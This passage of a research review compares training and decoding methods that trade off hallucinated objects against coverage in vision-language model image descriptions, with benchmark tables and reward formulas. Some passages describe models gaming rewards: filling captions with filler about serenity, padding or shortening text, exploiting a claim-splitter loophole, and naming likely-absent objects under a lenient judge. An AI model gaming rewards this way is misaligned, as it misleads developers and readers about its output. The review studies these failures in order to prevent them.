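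Moving the control from 1 to −1 lowered the 7B model's CHAIRi from 26.6 to 20.9 percent. Its descriptions named fewer objects (8.0 instead of 9.7), but coverage didn't fall (32.8 percent before, 33.9 after). The 13B model's CHAIRi dropped from 14.6 to 6.4 percent, though this model also used brackets, so the lenient scoring rule may explain part of the drop. Almost all of its change came between −0.5 and −1, so the control is less gradual than its continuous scale suggests. With only 100 photographs, small differences could be noise. An adjustable control still suits the naming threshold well, since the best setting depends on how much a false object harms a particular user.

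### Is a sparser description worse?

Someone who asks for a detailed description and gets one safe sentence hasn't got what they asked for, even if the sentence is true. They also can't tell that something is missing. A model may still answer correctly when asked about an object it left out, and CSR's answers to yes/no questions hardly changed after training. But a reader who doesn't know the object is there has no reason to ask about it.

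The argument for hedging or leaving out an uncertain object is that a false object can do more damage than a missing one. A reader may act on the false object, and a reader who discovers the error may stop trusting the true statements too. Readers also can't tell which objects in a long list are guesses unless the model marks them.

*Trust but Verify*, by Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, tests whether models can be both helpful and truthful. It introduces PROVE, a benchmark of 10,600 open-ended questions about photographs with very detailed human captions. A response's helpfulness score is the share of facts in the reference answer that it includes, and its truthfulness score is the share of its claims that the caption or image supports. These scores correspond to recall and precision, except that helpfulness covers only what the question asked for.

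| Model | Questions | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Describe | 57.6 | 84.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Describe | 49.7 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o | Specific query | 58.1 | 86.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Specific query | 51.0 | 87.6 |

Of the 12 models, GPT-4o was the most helpful and LLaVA-1.5-7B was the most truthful. LLaVA's advantage in truthfulness was larger on requests for a description, where a model has more freedom in what to mention. Even on these requests, GPT-4o scored almost eight points higher than LLaVA on helpfulness and only 2.6 points lower on truthfulness, a trade-off many users would accept.

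Across the 12 models, the correlation between helpfulness and truthfulness scores was weak and positive, at 0.1, which doesn't support the clear trade-off that Prabhu and colleagues describe. Without Qwen2-VL-2B, the least helpful model and one of the least truthful, it would be about −0.25, still far from significant with 11 models. Comparing models also mixes the effects of caution and ability, since a better model can be both more helpful and more truthful. The truthfulness score is less reliable than the helpfulness score. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.57, compared with 0.81 for helpfulness, and it overestimated truthfulness by 11 percent on average.

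One example scored by PROVE shows how hedging complicates the comparison. Asked what was on a tree, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only that there was a birdhouse. GPT-4o also mentioned a round object inside that "appears to be a clock or a barometer". The object was a pocket watch, so GPT-4o's answer included a real object and hedged appropriately about what it was. PROVE scored GPT-4o's answer higher than LLaVA's for helpfulness but lower for truthfulness, although the scores don't show which words made the difference.

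RefoMB also scores trustworthiness separately from overall quality. On its test set of 261 instructions, OmniLMM trained on its own feedback had a win rate against GPT-4V of 54.8 percent on trustworthiness but only 25.9 percent overall. Fewer false statements were evidently not enough to make its answers better overall. Missing detail may not be the reason, because GPT-4V is a stronger model in many ways. Training also raised the overall win rate from 16.5 to 25.9 percent, so the trained model was no less useful than before, at least by this judge's ratings.

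Evidence about what readers want is scarcer. The visually impaired readers in the study Rohrbach and colleagues cite disagreed about how to weigh correctness against detail, so no single threshold, or setting of F-beta, suits everyone. Blind readers can't look at the photograph to correct a false object or notice a missing one, so both mistakes matter particularly to them. A hedge could serve them better than a false or missing object, provided the model hedges when its prediction is actually uncertain.

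## Training for accuracy and detail together

Several groups have changed the training signal to reward a model for naming objects correctly, as well as penalizing it for naming them wrongly. Long and colleagues, who found that DPO can raise coverage, designed one such method using reinforcement learning. The model writes new descriptions throughout training, and each update makes high-scoring ones more likely. They found that the usual versions of reinforcement learning taught Qwen2.5-VL-7B to make fewer claims, which they attribute to sparse labels and shared credit.

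Labels are sparse if they cover few of the objects a model names. Under COCO's labels, for example, a model gets no credit for correctly mentioning a wetsuit. On average, only 2.7 objects in each of Qwen's training descriptions could be checked against the labels.

Shared credit means that every word in a response receives the same score. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method, samples several responses to a prompt and gives response $j$ the advantage

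$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_j$ is its reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the response, and a negative one lowers it. If a description with five true clauses and one false one scores below average, the update makes all six clauses less likely.

### Labels for presence and absence

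To make the labels denser, Long and colleagues built a dataset called DOPA (Dense Object Presence and Absence) from 5,000 COCO training photographs. They chose 160 labels for objects that Qwen2.5-VL-7B often names, and listed 894 words and phrases that refer to them. Every label is marked present or absent in every photograph, which gives 800,000 verdicts. The photographs contain an average of 10.75 labelled objects each, compared with about three COCO categories in Lee's sample.

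A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, supplied the verdicts. The researchers wrote more detailed instructions for labels that were difficult for the model, such as "chair" and "bench". They then checked 30 random photographs for each label by hand, and repeated the process until a fresh sample contained no errors. This check is weak for rare objects. Nearly half of the labels apply to fewer than 100 of the 5,000 photographs, so a random sample of 30 would more often than not include no photograph of the object.

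The instructions also tell Qwen3.6-27B to answer "unsupported" when it is unsure. A half-hidden bicycle could therefore count as absent, and a model that correctly named it would lose reward. With dense labels, fewer true claims go unrewarded, but the labels can still make a model less likely to name objects that are hard to see.

### A reward for each subsentence

The training method, SCAPO, divides a response into subsentences, which are roughly clauses, and scores each one separately. Let $n_{\text{hal}}$ be the number of listed objects in a subsentence that are absent from the image, $n_{\text{new}}$ the number of correct objects that the response has not named before, and $n_{\text{rep}}$ the number of correct objects that it has. The reward is

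$$r=\begin{cases}-r_h\,\lambda_h(n_{\text{hal}}) & \text{if } n_{\text{hal}}>0\\ -r_{\text{reg}} & \text{if it names no listed object}\\ r_g\,\lambda_g(n_{\text{new}})+r_{\text{rep}}\,\lambda_g(n_{\text{rep}}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The top line penalises invented objects, and correct objects in the same subsentence can't offset the penalty. The middle line discourages filler. The bottom line rewards new correct objects and can also reward repeated ones. Long and colleagues set $r_h=r_g=1$, $r_{\text{rep}}=0$ and $r_{\text{reg}}=0.1$, and used $\lambda(n)=\min(n,1)$ for both scaling functions, so only four rewards are possible.

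Suppose a photograph shows a woman with an umbrella and a dog beside a bench, but no handbag, and all five objects are on the list. The model writes, "A woman holds an umbrella, a dog sits beside her, a handbag lies on the bench, the woman looks calm, and the mood is peaceful."

| Subsentence | Listed objects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A woman holds an umbrella | 2 new | +1 |
| a dog sits beside her | 1 new | +1 |
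| a handbag lies on the bench | 1 wrong, 1 new | −1 |
| the woman looks calm | 1 repeated | 0 |
| and the mood is peaceful | none | −0.1 |

Each token's advantage is the reward of its own subsentence, so the handbag doesn't make the clause about the dog less likely.

Under this reward, naming an uncertain object can raise the expected score. A subsentence about one new object that has probability $p$ of being present earns $2p-1$ on average, which is more than filler earns if $p$ exceeds 45 percent and more than repeating an object earns if $p$ exceeds 50 percent. Under RLAIF-V's count of rejected claims, mentioning an uncertain object never raises the expected score.

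The settings also favor putting each object in its own subsentence, because a second new object in the same subsentence adds no reward but could turn a reward of 1 into a penalty of 1. A real object outside the 160 labels doesn't count as an object, so a subsentence that mentions only that object loses 0.1.

### Results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B

Long and colleagues used SCAPO to train one model on COCO's labels and another on DOPA's. The table gives hallucination rate and coverage in percent. The rates count each object once per description and pool all images.

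| Model | COCO labels | DOPA labels | AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.1 / 64.3 | 11.8 / 50.5 | 4.9 / 64.0 |
| SCAPO with COCO labels | 13.9 / 78.8 | 11.6 / 52.0 | 4.6 / 66.1 |
| SCAPO with DOPA labels | 13.4 / 73.7 | 9.4 / 69.6 | 4.8 / 73.2 |

The largest gain from DOPA is on a test that uses the same 160 labels and annotation procedure, but different photographs. AMBER has its own vocabulary, so it is better evidence that the improvement generalises. On AMBER, coverage rose by 9.2 points while the hallucination rate hardly changed.

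These figures imply that the trained model named more wrong objects as well as more correct ones. On DOPA's labels, it named about 38 percent more correct objects than the base model and about 7 percent more wrong ones. On AMBER, the increases were about 14 and 12 percent. The hallucination rate fell because correct objects increased faster than wrong ones. That is still an improvement, and saying less cannot explain it. But all these descriptions were responses to the prompt "Describe this image." The coverage results don't include a base model asked for more detail, which might also have named more objects.

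On AMBER, the harmonic mean of precision and coverage was 76.5 for the base model and 82.8 after SCAPO. It fell to 69.9 with GRPO and 61.1 with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, even though both were trained on DOPA's labels. If the GRPO and DAPO models hallucinated no more than the base model, their scores on the DOPA test imply coverage of only about 35 and 20 percent. In a separate test of detailed descriptions, the average number of facts dropped from 41.6 to 31.7 with GRPO and 24.3 with DAPO, but stayed near the base model's level with SCAPO.

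Ordinary DPO scored 77.7 on AMBER, slightly above the base model, so preference training does not always lead a model to say less. However, accuracy on AMBER's yes/no questions fell from 83.9 to 71.8 percent. SCAPO's accuracy on these questions was 87.4 percent, but the model first described the image and then used the description to answer. Without SCAPO training, the model reached 86.9 percent using the same method, so the training added only half a point.

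SCAPO also worked on the newer Qwen3-VL, with smaller gains. The combined score rose from 76.0 to 78.8 on AMBER and from 67.1 to 73.1 on DOPA's labels.

### What the ablations say about the two causes

Neither sparse labels nor shared credit alone made the model's descriptions cover less. With COCO's sparse labels, SCAPO raised coverage on all three tests, though only slightly outside COCO's categories. Sparse labels therefore seem to limit which objects a model learns to include in its descriptions.

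The evidence on shared credit comes from runs that gave each response a single score. When the score only penalized hallucination, the hallucination rate fell to 4 percent and coverage collapsed. When the score was the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, coverage rose, but the hallucination rate also rose, to 17 percent. Both runs used shared credit, so what the score rewarded must have determined whether the model said less.

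A plausible explanation is that detailed descriptions tend to score below average when only errors count, and shared credit then suppresses their true details. If coverage also counts, these descriptions may score above average, and shared credit reinforces their errors. Scoring each subsentence separately helps in both cases. Scoring single objects worked less well, with both the hallucination rate and coverage rising erratically.

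The tests of SCAPO's individual terms are less informative. Long and colleagues ran them on MMHal-Bench, where each question accounts for about one percentage point of the hallucination rate. The rate was 33.3 percent with the full method, 34.4 without the penalty for filler, and 37.5 when repeated objects earned the full reward. Those increases amount to one and four questions, and the results don't include coverage.

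### Changing the loss, the rewards or the pairs

One alternative is to keep preference pairs but apply the loss only to the phrases that differ. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, call their version DPA and the resulting models HALVA. They start from a correct description and replace some of its phrases with false ones. "A young man in a white shirt" might become "A young woman in a black dress", which gives two phrase pairs, man/woman and white shirt/black dress. For $N$ such pairs the loss is

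$$\mathcal{L}_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\frac{P(c_i)}{P(c_i)+P(h_i)}$$

where $P(c_i)$ and $P(h_i)$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the correct and false phrases. If "white shirt" has a probability of 0.02 and "black dress" 0.01, the pair contributes $-\log(2/3)$, or about 0.41. Words common to both versions contribute nothing, and a second term keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original. Because each false phrase replaces a true one, both versions contain about the same amount of detail, so the pairs give the model no reason to prefer the sparser text.

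On LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPA lowered CHAIRi from 15.4 to 11.7 percent, while average length fell from 100.6 to 92.2 words. It lowered the 13B model's CHAIRi only from 13.0 to 12.8 percent.

*OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead makes its pairs during training. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and a language model scores them against a reference answer. The method keeps pairs of answers with a large difference in score. An image generator then draws a picture that matches the worse answer, so if the model invented a second dog, the new picture would contain two dogs. Besides the usual DPO loss, another loss trains the model to give the better answer a higher probability with the real photograph than with the generated picture.

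Liu and colleagues also argue that omission is a form of hallucination, and they report coverage and a combined F1 for every method. The table gives their AMBER results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | CHAIR | Cover | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| DPA | 5.7 | 52.9 | 67.8 |
| OViP | 4.0 | 51.1 | 66.7 |
| GRPO | 4.8 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| DPO, pairs collected in advance | 3.7 | 48.9 | 64.9 |
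| RLAIF-V | 3.1 | 49.8 | 65.8 |
| OPA-DPO | 2.4 | 45.2 | 61.8 |

DPA and OViP both reduced hallucination and slightly increased coverage. DPA gained more coverage, and OViP removed more errors. Collecting pairs during training seems to help even without the generated images, since DPO with pairs collected this way kept Cover above 50.

GRPO did not reduce coverage in Liu and colleagues' experiment, although it cut coverage sharply in Long and colleagues'. The models and data differ, so the comparison is loose, but Liu and colleagues' reward compared each response with a reference answer instead of only penalising errors. Their result also suggests that shared credit alone does not reduce coverage.

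RLAIF-V lost almost no coverage in this test, which agrees with Lee's finding on AMBER. On Object HalBench, however, its F1 fell from 72.4 to 69.8, even though the share of responses with an invented object fell from 51.4 to 9.4 percent.

A third approach is to reward accuracy and detail separately. In *Painting with Words*, Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called FeedQuill. They split each response into small factual units and had several vision-language models check them. They trained one reward model to favour responses with a higher share of correct units, and another to favour responses with more units, correct or not. They then used reinforcement learning to maximise the sum of the two rewards. The table shows the effect on DeCapBench, a test of detailed captions scored with DCScore.

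| Reward | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Accuracy only | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Number of units only | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| Both | 34.5 | 37.7 |

Rewarding accuracy alone barely helped, and rewarding the number of units alone made results much worse, but rewarding both produced a large gain. FeedQuill also reduced the share of the 7B model's descriptions that contained an invented object from 47.8 to 5.1 percent, and CHAIRi from 25.3 to 2.6 percent.

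These CHAIR results don't include object coverage, so they don't show whether the model named fewer objects. The DCScore gain suggests that the model did not simply say less. But DCScore's recall also credits true units missing from the reference caption, so a model can raise it by adding any true statements, including obvious ones. FeedQuill's two rewards encourage something close to this.

### Choosing each sentence as the model writes

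Training fixes one balance between accuracy and detail for every user. Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, leave the model unchanged and let the user set the balance when it writes. The model proposes 30 versions of the next sentence, and the method keeps the one that gives the description the highest score:

$$s=w\,r_{\text{hal}}+(1-w)\,r_{\text{rec}}$$

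Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ comes from a model trained to recognise descriptions with fewer hallucinations, and $r_{\text{rec}}$ estimates coverage by comparing the text with the objects a detector finds in the image. The weight $w$ runs from 0, which rewards only coverage, to 1, which rewards only accuracy. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| $w$ | COCO: CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Coverage | AMBER: CHAIR | Hal | Cover |
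|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy decoding | 15.1 | 48.9 | 81.3 | 7.6 | 31.8 | 49.3 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 18.2 | 76.0 | 3.4 | 15.9 | 52.4 |
| 0.75 | 4.8 | 19.3 | 76.8 | 3.2 | 17.3 | 56.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 22.5 | 78.6 | 4.4 | 25.4 | 60.8 |
| 0.25 | 7.7 | 32.6 | 81.6 | 6.5 | 37.7 | 63.8 |
| 0 | 24.2 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 14.8 | 65.0 | 64.3 |

This is the clearest result on LLaVA-1.5-7B that shorter or less detailed descriptions cannot explain. At $w=0.25$, COCO coverage is slightly higher than with ordinary decoding, and CHAIRi is about half as high. Stopping earlier could not achieve this, because the base model reaches that coverage only with its full descriptions. On AMBER, a weight of 0.5 raises Cover by 11.5 points and still lowers both error rates.

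The best weight depends on the reader. At $w=0.25$, more of the AMBER descriptions contain an error than with ordinary decoding, because they name many more objects. Someone who needs every statement to be true would choose a weight near 1. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates and scores 30 candidates for every sentence it keeps.

### Rewarding coverage too much

The bottom row of that table shows the opposite failure. Training with coverage as the only reward raised coverage on COCO by four points, but nearly three quarters of the descriptions contained an invented object.

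A caption can also become worse without becoming less accurate. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) found that rewards for correctness and coverage can produce repetitive, mechanical text. One of the models they tested, CapRL-3B, was rewarded for captions that let a text-only model answer questions about the image. Its captions were about three times as long as those of its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. It scored higher than the base model on a question-answering test (82.6 versus 70.0) but lower on CapArena, which compares captions in pairs (−50.6 versus −34.0).

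Their own method combines rewards for precision, coverage and writing quality. Removing the reward for writing quality nearly doubled the average caption length, from 203 to 375. DCScore, which measures accuracy and coverage, rose from 52.0 to 53.4, but the captions were worse overall, and their CapArena score fell from −12.0 to −51.0.

In the same experiments, training could also easily make captions shorter. The full method withholds the reward for writing quality from captions less than half or more than twice as long as the reference caption. Without a length rule, caption length fell to 81, compared with 131 for the base model, even though the method rewarded coverage. An upper limit alone did not prevent this. Adding the three rewards before normalising them, as GRPO normally does, also led to short captions and a DCScore below the base model's. Normalising each reward separately avoids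 this, probably because a reward that varies widely can no longer dominate the others.

To discourage filler, the method also counts a statement as correct only if it is true and refers to something a person could point to in the image. Without this rule, the model filled its captions with remarks about serenity and balance, and DCScore fell to 39.2. RLAIF-V's claim splitter left a similar loophole.

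*ClaimDiff-RL* trains a model with an adjustable balance between wrong and missing facts. A judge compares the model's caption with a reference, checks each difference against the image, and records errors by type and severity. With all errors weighted equally, captions from Qwen3-VL-32B averaged 2.18 hallucinations and 0.49 missing facts. Penalising severe errors more heavily reduced hallucinations to 1.32 but raised missing facts to 0.92. The method also penalises repetition and frequent hedging. It treats "possibly" as an error only where the image is clear, which is better than treating all hedged claims as assertions or excusing them all.

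### Training without outside labels

A self-aligned model has no annotated list of objects, and every method in this section used information from outside the model. SCAPO used verdicts from a larger model, and DPA used Gemini and human annotations. FeedQuill used other vision-language models, OViP used reference answers, and reward-guided decoding used preference data and an object detector. The two captioning methods from 2026 used commercial models as judges and as sources of reference captions.

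In the BalCapRL experiments, removing the coverage reward lowered DCScore only from 52.0 to 51.8, still far above the base model's 43.3. The length floor and the rule about pointing may therefore achieve much of what the coverage reward is meant to achieve. A developer could set a length floor without any labels, although a model can meet it by repeating itself.

A model that learns only from its own descriptions may also gain less detail. With FeedQuill, preference data made from the model's own responses raised its DeCapBench score from about 25 to only 26.3, while data made from other models' responses raised it to 34.8. Other models' responses may contain details that the model tends to miss in its own. Lee's restoration method has a similar limit because it can add only objects that the base model names.

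SCAPO's reward is perhaps the easiest to adapt, because it depends only on whether each object the model names is in the image, not on the objects the description leaves out. The model could check this by answering a yes/no question about each object, as in RLAIF-V. None of these studies tested this version.

A lenient judge could do more harm under SCAPO's reward than in RLAIF-V. In RLAIF-V, a false object that the judge accepts only escapes a penalty, but under SCAPO's reward it would earn a full point. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of true objects and accepts 30 percent of false ones. If an object has probability $p$ of being present, the judge accepts it with probability $0.3+0.65p$. Naming the object has a positive expected reward when this exceeds one half, which happens when $p$ is above 31 percent instead of 50 percent, so the model would learn to name objects that are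 probably absent.

A larger penalty could correct this. For this judge, a penalty of about 1.7 for each rejected object would bring the threshold back to 50 percent. But the right penalty depends on how often the judge accepts false objects, which a developer can measure only with photographs whose contents are known.
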